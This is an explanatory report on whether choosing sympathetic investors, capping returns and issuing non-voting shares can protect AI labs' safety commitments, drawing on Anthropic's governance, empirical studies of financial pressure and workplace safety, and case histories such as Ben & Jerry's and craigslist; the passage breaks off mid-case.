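# Investor selection, capped returns and non-voting shares as protection for an AI lab's safety commitments

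## What does a lab's safety commitment need protecting from?

AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train large AI models and sell access to them. Several have published safety commitments, which are promises to limit, delay or refuse something for the sake of safety. They also need a lot of money from investors. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that year's leading models to cost about $1 billion to train and the next generation nearer $10 billion. Investors usually want a return, and a safety commitment can conflict with that. Some labs have therefore tried to arrange their finances so that investors cannot overturn their commitments, or have little wish to. They have chosen investors who sympathise with their aims, limited what investors can earn, and sold non-voting shares.

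### What a commitment looks like, and what it costs

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first issued in September 2023, is an early and much-copied example. The policy rested on "if-then" commitments, as Anthropic (2026) explained when it announced the third version. If a model passed a certain level of capability, such as enough biological knowledge to help someone make a weapon, the company had to have stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, Anthropic also promised in the original policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

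Other commitments limit who a lab sells to. In September 2025 Anthropic said it would stop selling to companies with majority Chinese ownership, to keep its technology from military and intelligence use. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported an executive's estimate that this would cost "the low hundreds of millions of dollars" in revenue.

Some promises are much looser. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, Amodei said the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe (NPR, *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026). The pledge has no threshold or date, so an outsider would struggle to show that Anthropic had broken it.

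A lab can predict the revenue it will lose by refusing a customer more easily than the revenue it will lose by delaying a release. In the summer of 2022 Anthropic, then a firm of about 50 people, had finished training the first Claude, but Amodei chose to keep testing it internally because he feared that releasing it would start a race. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Perrigo judged that the decision had probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told him he suspected the decision was right but called it "not totally clear-cut".

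A larger company has more to lose by delaying a launch. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a lab that has already promised a model to customers and reserved the computing capacity to run it. The safety team asks for more tests, the sales team wants to launch, and the finance chief foresees a shortfall in the quarter's results. During the delay, the lab may still have to pay for computing and meet its obligations to customers. Sharma advises boards to model a 90-day pause before they approve any launch, to learn whether pausing would itself cause a financial crisis.

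### Shares, boards and funding

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on profits, though a company can issue shares that carry only one of these. Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and approves the company's largest decisions.

Directors owe legal duties to the company and its shareholders, and in an ordinary company those duties can push them to favour the more profitable choice. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) reports an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, about Elon Musk's 2022 offer for Twitter. The offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong owner for the site.

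A public benefit corporation is meant to loosen that bind. It is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before offering shares to the public, gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This corporate structure gives directors more permission than instruction. Anthropic has described the effect as "legal latitude" to weigh outside harms, for instance when deciding whether to deploy a system. Directors can defend either withholding a model or releasing it by pointing to the balance they struck.

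Young companies usually raise money in venture funding rounds. Every year or two, or more often in AI, the company sells new shares to a few investors and negotiates the price and terms with them. Later it may hold an initial public offering (IPO), after which anyone can buy its shares on a stock exchange and the price moves daily. Anthropic completed an IPO in November 2026, with 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The change matters for the tools discussed below because a private company can turn an investor away, while a listed company has little control over who buys its shares on the market.

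### How investors influence a company

Shareholders can undo a safety commitment most directly by voting. With enough votes they can replace the directors, and new directors can replace the chief executive or withdraw a policy. The threat of a vote is often enough, since managers can foresee the result. A company can give somebody else the power to choose directors. At Anthropic, a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board, though shareholders have kept some power to override it.

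Investors can also refuse to fund the next round, or attach conditions to it. A lab that spends faster than it earns depends on that money, so even an investor who doesn't yet own shares can have leverage over it. In 2024, Perrigo raised the possibility that large technology companies might fund Anthropic on condition that it changed its public benefit structure. Some deals build in this leverage from the start through staged financing, in which each instalment depends on a condition or on the investor's fresh consent.

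Investors and lenders can also gain influence over a lab through contracts. A strategic investor, meaning a shareholder that also does business with the company, may have no vote but still supply something the lab cannot run without, such as cloud computing or chips. Anthropic stated in its registration document that the holders of its non-voting shares are primarily strategic business partners. Lenders can write conditions into a loan, such as a minimum level of cash, and demand early repayment if the borrower falls short.

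Unhappy shareholders can sell. If many do, the share price falls, the company raises less money from new shares, and the holdings of founders and staff lose value. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that when safety decisions hurt the bottom line "the stock price will react", which gives investors a reason to press the company. Founders and staff also own enough for the price to matter to them. NPR put each co-founder's stake at more than $20 billion and the employees' combined holdings at an estimated $232 billion.

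Shareholders can sue directors for neglecting their duties. Public benefit status weakens this threat somewhat, and shareholders can in principle sue to defend the mission as well as to attack it. Suing to defend it may be difficult, however. Sharma notes that outside shareholders who want to enforce the terms of Anthropic's Trust must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of votes for at least a year before the case and throughout it.

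Finally, investors influence the people they fund by sitting in meetings with them, offering introductions and advice, and explaining what the market expects. This influence is the hardest to study because it leaves little public trace. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, Fried and Reiter describe the usual worry that people appointed to guard a company's mission will let profit override it, because they face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees who hold shares, and have no incentive of their own to resist.

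### Three tools

Choosing investors means taking money only or mainly from people who accept the lab's aims. Some of Anthropic's earliest investors had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members took catastrophic risks from AI seriously before most other people did. These investors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

A return cap limits the total an investor can receive, usually to a multiple of the amount they invested. With a cap of ten times, an investor who puts in $10 million can receive at most $100 million. Any value left after the capped investors have received their full share, called the residual, goes elsewhere, for example to a charity. OpenAI adopted a cap in 2019 and later gave it up.

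A lab can withhold votes from investors by selling non-voting shares, which give holders a claim on profits but no vote on general company matters. Founders can get much the same result by giving their own shares extra votes.

The table sets the tools against the ways in which investors exert influence. It shows what each tool could do in principle.

| Investor influence | Choosing investors | Capping returns | Withholding votes |
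|---|---|---|---|
| Voting directors out | Makes a hostile vote less likely | Weakens the motive of investors near the cap | Removes the power, apart from votes that the law reserves to all shares |
| Refusing the next round, or attaching conditions | Helps if sympathisers have enough money | May make matters worse, since new investors have less to gain | No direct effect |
| Using supply and loan contracts | Helps if the lab can avoid depending on unsympathetic suppliers and lenders | No effect on what suppliers and lenders earn from their contracts | No effect |
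| Selling shares | Patient holders may sell less readily | Little effect unless the shares' value is near the cap | No effect |
| Suing | Makes a suit less likely | May lower the sum at stake | Little effect, unless the right to sue depends on votes held |
| Persuading | Changes what investors argue for | Gives investors near the cap less reason to push for growth | Removes the threat behind the advice but not the advice |

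Withholding votes protects strongly against one kind of influence but weakly against nearly all the others. Choosing investors affects every kind, but only while those investors keep their shares and have enough money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested about $500 million in Anthropic while its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, identified as an effective altruist. FTX then collapsed, and a consortium bought most of its stake in a sale meant to raise money for the people FTX had defrauded.

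### Can they, do they want to, and who keeps the promise?

Arguments about these tools often run together three questions that need separate answers.

Whether investors can force a change depends on the lab's insulation, the degree to which its leaders can make a decision that investors are unable to reverse or punish. Investors without votes may be unable to reverse a delay but still able to punish it by selling their shares or declining to invest in the next funding round.

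Some investors may want a lab to keep its safety commitments because they regard caution as good business. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Perrigo that the company's "essential bet" was that safer technology would make more money. If he is right, investors and safety staff will often agree, and the lab will need less protection. But investors can change their minds, and new investors can replace them.

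A lab's safety commitment still depends on the people shielded from investors, because the shield protects whatever they decide, including a decision to drop the commitment. At Anthropic those people are mainly the founders and the trustees. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) repeats a remark from The Verge by Ann Lipton, a law professor, that outsiders either trust them to balance society's interests properly or do not. The founders are also among the largest beneficiaries of a rising share price, so they have a financial motive even when outside investors are kept at a distance.

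Pressure also comes from rivals and governments, which investor selection, capped returns and non-voting shares do not constrain. A rival may release a model first, and a government customer may be angry with the lab. In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute with the company. Amodei (2026) confirmed the designation in *Where things stand with the Department of War*.

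### Why an untested commitment proves little

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". To see why, suppose, with invented numbers, that a well-protected lab would keep a promise that requires little sacrifice 99 times in 100, and a badly protected lab 95 times. An observer who sees the promise kept would learn almost nothing about which kind of lab made it. Now suppose the promise requires a large sacrifice, and the well-protected lab would keep it 80 times in 100 against 20 for the other. The well-protected lab is now four times as likely to keep the promise, so seeing it kept gives the observer useful evidence about which kind of lab made it.

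A costly decision tests whether a safety commitment is insulated from investors only if they wanted a different decision and tried to force it. Amodei's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 was expensive, and it is fair evidence that he was willing to forgo money. It is much weaker evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic's investors had known the cost and fought him over it.

Long quiet periods can mislead for the same reason. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who could override it on the brand's social mission. According to Fried and Reiter, the two sides settled their conflicts privately for about two decades. They didn't fight openly until 2021, over sales in Israel, and Unilever overrode the directors the following year.

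A lab may also change a commitment before it has to honor it. Anthropic brought in its stricter safeguards in May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost, but it came to doubt that it could meet the policy's higher levels alone. In February 2026, before reaching those levels, it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. In its announcement, the company cited ambiguous measurements of risk, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that no single company could easily meet. Semafor relayed an executive's remark that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Pressure from shareholders was not among the stated reasons. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and no limit on investors' votes or returns would have prevented the company from writing any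 of them.

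## Does pressure from investors make companies less safe?

Investor selection, return caps and non-voting shares all rest on the assumption that pressure from investors makes a company less careful. AI labs are too few and too young to test this on. But other industries have decades of records on injuries, deaths and pollution, and economists have studied how those records vary with who owned or financed each company. Most of the studies find that financial pressure does harm. Some investors have made workplaces safer, though, so the effect depends on how the pressure works and who pays when something goes wrong.

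### Shortage of cash

Safety measures cost money immediately, but their benefits come slowly. A factory that stops a machine for repair loses output that day, and its managers may never know whether the repair prevented an accident. This makes safety easy to cut when money is short.

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, tested this with US government survey records from 2002 to 2009, covering 25,380 workplaces owned by 2,251 companies. They followed each workplace as its parent company's debt changed. Injuries were 5.6% higher the year after debt rose by about 22% of the company's assets, which is a typical difference between companies.

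Companies that borrow heavily may differ in other ways, so Cohn and Wardlaw also looked at three changes in companies' cash that were unrelated to safety. In 2004 the US government cut the tax on profits brought home from abroad. In 2007 and 2008 credit markets froze, which hurt companies with loans falling due. Throughout the period, swings in the oil price changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses. Each time, injuries fell where cash increased or rose where it shrank. The estimates imply that extra yearly cash flow worth about 15% of assets would reduce injuries by 8.4% to 11.9%.

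None of this evidence is conclusive. The oil test relied on 150 workplaces from only 19 companies, and in the credit-freeze test the two groups' injury rates were already following different trends before the crisis. Cohn and Wardlaw caution that the debt result is not strong evidence of cause and effect. Still, another explanation would have to account for three unrelated events.

Lenders can create the same pressure deliberately. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that safety worsened after companies broke the terms of their loans, which gave creditors the power to demand cuts.

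Having plenty of money doesn't necessarily make a company safer, though. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied US metal mines when world prices rose. The mines had more to spend on safety, but each hour of stopped production also cost them more, and injuries and breaches of safety rules increased substantially. When mines received extra cash without that added reason to keep producing, injuries fell. The study covers one industry and short-term price movements, but it separates the effect of being able to afford a pause from the effect of having more to lose by pausing, even though the two usually occur together.

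### Short-term targets

Stock-market analysts forecast what listed companies will earn, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it earns less than they predicted. eBay's share price dropped 22% when the company missed a forecast for the end of 2004 by one cent a share, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017).

*Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared companies that met or only just beat their earnings forecasts with companies that missed or comfortably beat them. Companies that only just reach a forecast are more likely to have strained to do so. The sample was 35,350 yearly workplace records from 868 companies between 2002 and 2011, according to an article on the research reposted by Metroforensics (2017). OHS Insider reported that about one worker in 24 suffered an injury or illness at companies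 that met or only just beat their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at the others. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel estimated the gap at 5% to 15%.

The study linked the injuries to heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending. Weak business alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since companies that missed their forecasts were in the safer group. But this is still a correlation, and a rush of orders could both lift a company's earnings to the forecast and tire out its workers.

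Analysts set targets that managers may cut corners to reach, but they also ask questions that managers have to answer, which may make companies safer. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at companies that more analysts follow, particularly those with weak internal governance or few unionised workers. Managers at companies with more analyst coverage were also more likely to discuss safety on calls with investors.

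### Private equity

Private equity firms buy whole companies, largely with borrowed money that the companies then have to repay, and usually sell them after three to seven years. Fund managers typically keep 20% of the profits. They therefore have unusually strong reasons to raise a company's value quickly and enough control to change how it operates.

Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021), in *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, studied what happened to patients when private equity firms bought US nursing homes. They identified 1,674 purchased homes and used records of 4.2 million short-stay patients on Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. A simple comparison of purchased homes with other for-profit homes, before and after the sale, showed a rise of about 2% in deaths during the stay or in the 90 days after it.

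That figure probably understates the harm, because the homes began admitting healthier patients after the sale. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues relied on people's tendency to choose a nursing home close by. Patients who lived nearer to a private-equity-owned home were more likely to go there, but were otherwise very similar to patients who lived farther away. This comparison gave an 11% increase in deaths, or about two more for every 100 patients. That would mean about 22,500 additional deaths over twelve years.

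The homes had cut hours per patient-day by 3% for nursing assistants, who provide most of the everyday care. The homes' interest payments had more than tripled. The method corrects for which patients chose a home, but its main weakness is that it only partly corrects for which homes the firms chose to buy. Some earlier studies of smaller areas found little change in quality.

Newer hospital research also found worse patient outcomes after private equity acquisitions, though not on every measure. Kannan and colleagues compared 49 acquired hospitals with 293 similar ones, according to HealthDay's *Drop in Hospital Salaries, Staffing Reported After Private Equity Acquisitions* (2025). The acquired hospitals cut pay and staff, and deaths in their emergency departments rose relative to the others. Deaths in intensive care did not change significantly, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing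 cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds*. The acquired hospitals also transferred more patients elsewhere, which makes their death rates harder to interpret. An earlier study found 25% more preventable harms, such as infections, on inpatient wards after acquisitions, according to Harvard Medical School.

Factory and shop workers fared better after private equity buyouts. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) studied purchases of listed US companies between 1997 and 2007. It compared injuries in the four years before and after each purchase with those at similar-sized workplaces in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11.1% to 15.0% relative to their earlier level. Government inspectors making surprise visits also found fewer violations, so the companies were probably not just reporting fewer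 injuries.

Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners had collected more data and watched operations more closely. Some also said the owners planned further ahead. One said that owners sometimes planned for lower earnings in the first two years, and that "you don't have that luxury in a public environment". Cohn and colleagues treat this idea as speculative. Injuries fell less at companies that took on more debt, which fits the evidence on cash shortage. Injuries did not fall at companies that were already private, although that sample was small. Private equity firms may also have picked companies that were ready to improve.

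A likely reason the same kind of owner makes warehouses safer and nursing homes deadlier is who pays for the harm. Injured workers cost their employer money through lost time, insurance and the higher wages that dangerous jobs command. Cohn and Wardlaw put the total at roughly $99,000 per injury. A nursing home that provides worse care may lose very little, because the government supplies about 75% of its revenue, families struggle to judge quality, and demand hardly responds to published ratings. An owner with strong financial incentives will tend to fix the problems that reduce profits and may worsen the ones that don't.

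### Scattered shareholders

Greenhouse gases are another useful test because the company that emits them bears almost none of the damage. Shive and Forster (2019), in *Corporate governance and pollution externalities of public and private firms*, used US environmental records from 2007 to 2016 to compare three groups: listed companies, companies owned by private equity firms, and independent private companies. After adjusting for industry, state, size and debt, they found that independent private companies emitted about 33% less than listed ones, and about 72% less among the largest emitters. Private-equity-owned companies emitted about as much as listed ones.

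Only 8.4% of the companies with emissions data were independent private ones, and 2.3% had private equity owners. Many private energy companies in the US are customer-owned cooperatives, which may behave differently for reasons that have little to do with avoiding the stock market. Before the adjustments, listed companies emitted less per dollar of revenue. Still, the result fits the pattern in the injury and nursing-home studies, because private equity owners again showed no sign of reducing a harm that other people bore.

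Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, followed 4,257 US coal mines. Some moved between private and listed owners, which allowed a comparison of the same mine, with the same coal and machinery, under both. Under listed owners, mines produced 13.2% more coal per hour worked. Violations that inspectors judged unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, while those judged most likely to cause one did not increase. Deaths rose about fourfold relative to the sample's average. The estimate for deaths is less certain than the one for violations because fatal accidents are rare. Owners also don't decide at random when to sell a mine or list a company.

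Chen and Wittry (2026), in *Production and Externalities*, returned to the coal records with an explanation. A single large owner can watch a manager closely. When thousands of people each own a little, watching is costly and nobody has much reason to do it, so the company pays the manager for results instead. In their model, a mine under normal working produces a lot of coal in good conditions and a little in bad ones. Overworking it gives high output in both, at the cost of more danger. Suppose *p* is the chance that the mine produces anything at all, *η* the chance of bad conditions, and *W*<sub>H</sub> and *W*<sub>L</sub> the manager's pay for high and low output. Overworking the mine then raises the manager's expected pay by

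*pη*(*W*<sub>H</sub> − *W*<sub>L</sub>).

Managers are tempted to neglect safety whenever they earn more for high output than for low output. Owners may knowingly accept this, because they lose less from fines and stoppages than society as a whole loses from the accidents.

Chen and Wittry found that when private mining companies went public, production rose by 11% and safety violations rose by 33%. The increases were concentrated in companies whose ownership had spread out the most and those that relied more on bonuses. The increases were smaller where unions were strong, enforcement was stricter or boards were independent.

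They also used a political decision as a test. In the mid-2010s the governments of California and Norway ordered two large public investors, the pension fund CalPERS and Norges Bank Investment Management, to sell their shares in producers of thermal coal, which power stations burn. The order did not cover the coal that steelmakers use. Both investors were known for monitoring managers. After they sold their shares, thermal coal companies raised the profit targets for managers' bonuses, and production and violations rose. Steel-coal companies did not change in these ways. The two kinds of coal may have faced different markets in those years, so this is good evidence but not proof. The two coal studies also share an author and a data source, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmations of each other.

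### What the three tools could change

A return cap mainly weakens strong financial incentives. In the coal model, a manager whose pay is the same for high and low output gains nothing by overworking the mine. Similarly, an investor who has reached a cap gains nothing from further growth. But the model is about the manager's pay, and a lab could cap its investors' returns while giving executives and staff uncapped shares or bonuses. A cap also doesn't relieve a shortage of cash. And it could give investors less reason to monitor managers, when Chen and Wittry blame weak monitoring for the added danger in coal mines.

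Withholding votes should help most when managers take risks because they fear for their jobs. Gilje and Wittry found some support for this, since the decline in safety occurred only in years when coal prices were falling, which is when shareholders find it hardest to tell bad luck from bad management. The pollution data are less encouraging. Shive and Forster looked at two common defences against hostile shareholders: staggered boards, which let shareholders replace only some of the directors each year, and poison pills, which make an unwanted takeover very expensive. Neither was associated with lower emissions, and companies that had promised executives a large payment if they lost their jobs in a takeover emitted more. These defences are weaker than removing shareholders' votes, but the results suggest that job security doesn't automatically make managers more careful. Managers of a company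 with non-voting shares can also still face pressure from loans and earnings forecasts.

Sympathetic investors could affect more of the mechanisms by providing cash in a bad year, accepting lower profits for a while, or setting gentler targets. Gilje and Wittry found that the difference between private and listed ownership appeared only at mines near the company's headquarters, perhaps because private owners felt responsible to people they lived among. A lab raising money would find it hard to recreate that closeness between its investors and the people its safety decisions affect.

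The mines became less safe when governments with ethical objections to coal forced the two public investors out. Chen and Wittry argue that such shareholders can restrain dangerous production simply by monitoring managers, even if they are not especially concerned about the people at risk. A lab that wants protection from its investors may therefore lose a useful check on its managers if it also discourages investors from paying attention.

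### How far this applies to AI labs

Labs share some of the conditions that made other companies less safe. They spend heavily before they earn, and the benefits of extra testing are hard to show investors. The metal mines may be the most relevant comparison for a lab with a popular product. Growing demand gives the lab more money for safety work but also makes each week of delay more expensive. In the mines, the second effect was stronger.

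Workplace injuries are much more common than the disasters AI labs fear most. The average workplace in Cohn and Wardlaw's sample had about four injuries a year for every 100 workers, so a manager could see within a year or two whether precautions were working. Private equity owners who improved safety could use those numbers to guide them. An AI disaster, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, might happen once or never. A lab could weaken its testing for years without any visible result, so even good managers and attentive shareholders would be slow to notice.

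They also differ in who suffers. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would have no dealings with the lab responsible, and its shareholders could lose no more than the value of their shares. That makes labs more like polluters than warehouses, and in the evidence on polluters, strong owners did little to help. But emissions are a steady by-product of normal business, while a disaster might destroy the lab that caused it. Investors would therefore have some reason to prevent one, though far less than the public would.

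Almost all these studies measure small lapses that add up, like postponed repairs, thinly staffed shifts and overworked miners. A lab's safety commitment may instead depend on a few decisions by senior people, such as whether to delay a release. The percentages therefore can't show how much more likely a lab under pressure is to break a promise.

The coal mines are the closest comparison for rare disasters, because the hazards that increased there were the unlikely ones. A lab under pressure might save money in the same way, by keeping the precautions that prevent everyday embarrassments and cutting those against unlikely dangers. Federal inspectors could see this in the mines because they had recorded hazards by likelihood for decades, and they could issue fines before anyone died. AI labs have no comparable record of inspections.

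## When have financiers made companies abandon earlier commitments?

When a company drops a promise in a single decision, case histories are the best way to see who forced it. The five cases below come from ice cream, classified advertising, craft sales, dairy and messaging. In each, someone with money in the company came into conflict with a promise its founders or leaders had made, though the company did not always abandon it.

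### Ben & Jerry's: a board that chose its own members

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it both to sell ice cream and to campaign on political issues. By 1999 its share price had fallen nearly 50% from its peak, which attracted buyers. *The Truth About Ben & Jerry's* (Page and Katz, 2012) calls it "popular legend" that corporate law then compelled the directors to accept Unilever's generous bid. They had more room to refuse than the legend suggests, because Vermont law allowed directors to consider employees, communities and the benefits of staying independent, as Fried and Reiter point out, and the founders controlled the company through a dual-class structure.

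Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000 on unusual terms. The merger agreement, an exhibit to Cohen's *Ben and Jerrys v. Conopco Declaration of Ben Cohen With Exhibits* (2022), created a board of 11, with one seat for the chief executive and one for a Unilever appointee. Nearly all the other directors came to be "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Unilever had to elect their nominees and could remove a Class I director only if a majority of them asked it to in writing. The board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of the brand. It could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing a recipe, approving an advertisement or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that doing so would damage the brand.

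Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could also sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement. A Unilever lawyer later said, "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock", according to *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a brief filed by the former directors and the Ben & Jerry's Foundation.

The same agreement left Unilever with most of the practical power. Unilever appointed, paid and could dismiss the chief executive, as long as it first consulted a committee of the board in good faith. If the two sides couldn't agree on the annual business plan, Unilever decided. The board could veto certain actions, but the people who carried out its wishes worked for a chief executive Unilever had chosen.

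This was enough for about twenty years. According to the board, the chief executive proposed closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, in 2008. The board objected that the closure would breach the social mission, and Unilever kept the factory open.

### The dispute over Israel

In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories and would not renew the licence of Avi Zinger, who made and sold its products in Israel. Its board had decided this against Unilever's wishes. The chief executive then added a sentence to the announcement, against the board's wishes, saying the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The directors had to send their own version to NBC.

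Investors reacted quickly. More than 30 US states had laws against doing business with companies that boycott Israel, and at least six ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever shares. Nelson Peltz, an activist investor (one who buys shares to press for changes), was building a stake in Unilever through his Trian fund. In late 2021 he met Unilever's chief executive and advised him to end the boycott. Unilever announced at the end of May 2022 that Peltz would join its board.

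A month later Unilever transferred to Zinger the permanent right to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. In its *Complaint in Ben Jerrys Homemade Inc. v. Conopco Inc*, Ben & Jerry's (2022) objected that Unilever had acted without the independent board's consent. The companies settled that December. Unilever promised money for humanitarian causes and agreed again to respect the board's authority, but Zinger kept his rights.

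Investors clearly added to the pressure on Unilever, and the timing fits the view that they forced the reversal, but Unilever had other reasons to give way and might well have done so without them. Zinger had sued, and the transfer settled his case. Israel's competition authority was investigating, and Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers because of where they live. Unilever's shares lost almost $10 billion in value around the time of the announcement, though it had also just published disappointing results.

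Critics say the directors, not Unilever, had abandoned the original bargain. Fried and Reiter argue that the historical mission covered matters such as sustainability, charity and opposition to growth hormones in milk, and that the company's articles call the mission "nonpartisan". The company had sold ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s. (Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.) The directors have a reasonable reply, since the merger agreement let the mission's priorities evolve, the articles mention injustice in "international communities", and the brief describes campaigns before the sale on Cold War spending and the Gulf War. Neither reading is absurd, so an owner who overrides the guardians of a loosely worded mission can claim to be defending it.

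### How Ben & Jerry's lost its independent directors

The directors sued again in November 2024. They allege that Unilever blocked a statement calling for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board if they published it. They also allege that Peter ter Kulve, the head of Unilever's ice-cream business, pressured Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever. In February 2024 he allegedly told Stever, "I will get rid of them or fire you if they don't change." A performance review faulted Stever for giving in to the board, and in March 2025 Unilever said it intended to replace him. Unilever also held back most of a year's funding for the foundation while it carried out an audit.

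These are one side's claims. *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism* (Stempel, 2026) reports that Unilever denied censoring the brand and said Stever had resigned voluntarily. The directors had already lost on one point in March 2024, when an arbitrator found that Unilever had acted reasonably in refusing to fund two charities chosen by the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal.

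Unilever separated its ice-cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum, in December 2025. Magnum had told investors that the separation would not change Ben & Jerry's governance, according to the former directors' brief. Within days of the separation, it introduced a nine-year limit on Ben & Jerry's directors' service that included years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that six of the eight directors had gone by late January 2026, leaving two with links to the parent company.

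Ben & Jerry's (2025) presented the changes as good governance, in line with the merger agreement and with standard codes for company boards. The former directors answer that the agreement barred Unilever and its successors from removing them without a written request from a majority of them, and that nobody had made one. Magnum's account was that it had changed the rules on who could serve but had removed no one.

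A federal judge dismissed most of the directors' lawsuit in August 2026. He ruled that neither they nor the foundation had the right to sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. Any such right that two directors held in 2000 did not help the directors who sued. The judge allowed a challenge to the new eligibility rules, so the courts have not yet settled whether the removals were lawful.

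Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's said it had selected three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation. *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga* (Wells-Spackman, 2026) reports Cohen's claim that the company added the directors improperly. A company spokesperson replied that the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors have backgrounds in civil rights, environmental justice and free speech, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026), so they may be more than figureheads, but they owe their seats to the company they are meant to restrain.

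In September, Magnum accused Mittal in court of creating a toxic culture and channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded. Her lawyers called the accusations part of a campaign to intimidate her (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). The founders were still trying to separate the brand from Magnum in late October, when Magnum announced that quarterly revenue had risen more than 12% (Neerman, *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, 2026).

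In spring 2025, van den Hoek (2025) judged the independent board's formal control "surprisingly resilient" in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, but less than a year later the board's members were gone. Another of her conclusions has held up better, namely that shareholders' rights to vote and sell their stakes ultimately shape a company, and that founders who give up ownership have little left to rely on.

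### craigslist: losing in court and keeping the promise

craigslist is a website of classified advertisements, most of them free. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, ran it as a public service and declined many chances to make more money from it. They had no special legal protection for this approach. They simply owned most of the company, with 42.6% and 29% of the shares.

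The auction company eBay bought the remaining 28.4% of craigslist in 2004, mostly from an early colleague of Newmark's. In 2007 it launched a competing classifieds site in the United States. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three defences. They staggered the board elections, so that eBay no longer had enough votes to elect a director. They adopted a poison pill to deter eBay from buying more shares. They also offered extra shares to any owner who gave craigslist the first chance to buy its stake. eBay refused the offer, and its holding shrank to 24.9%.

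eBay sued in Delaware, where craigslist was incorporated. The founders argued that they were protecting the site's culture, including from the possibility that their heirs would one day sell to eBay. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the judge, William Chandler, accepted that they sincerely believed in that culture. But he held that directors who had "chosen a for-profit corporate form" could not use a poison pill to defend a culture for its own sake, without showing that it served the shareholders. He cancelled the pill and the share offer, and let the staggered elections stand.

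eBay won the more important legal points and changed almost nothing about the website. Newmark and Buckmaster still had the votes to run it as they liked, and eBay sold its shares back to craigslist in 2015. The ruling is a bigger threat to companies whose founders have died, sold their shares or lost their majority, since those companies need legal defences more.

Delaware has since given directors more freedom. It created the public benefit corporation in 2013, and a court confirmed in 2026 that directors of such a company have no duty to seek the highest price, according to Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026). This lets directors turn down a high bid for the sake of the mission, but it also gives them more freedom to hand control to a financier. In the 2026 case, a company called MPower had agreed to borrow roughly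 $28 million from investment funds. The funds gained the right to appoint most of the board and could convert their debt into shares, which would cut the other shareholders' ownership from 74.5% to 15%. The other shareholders sued.

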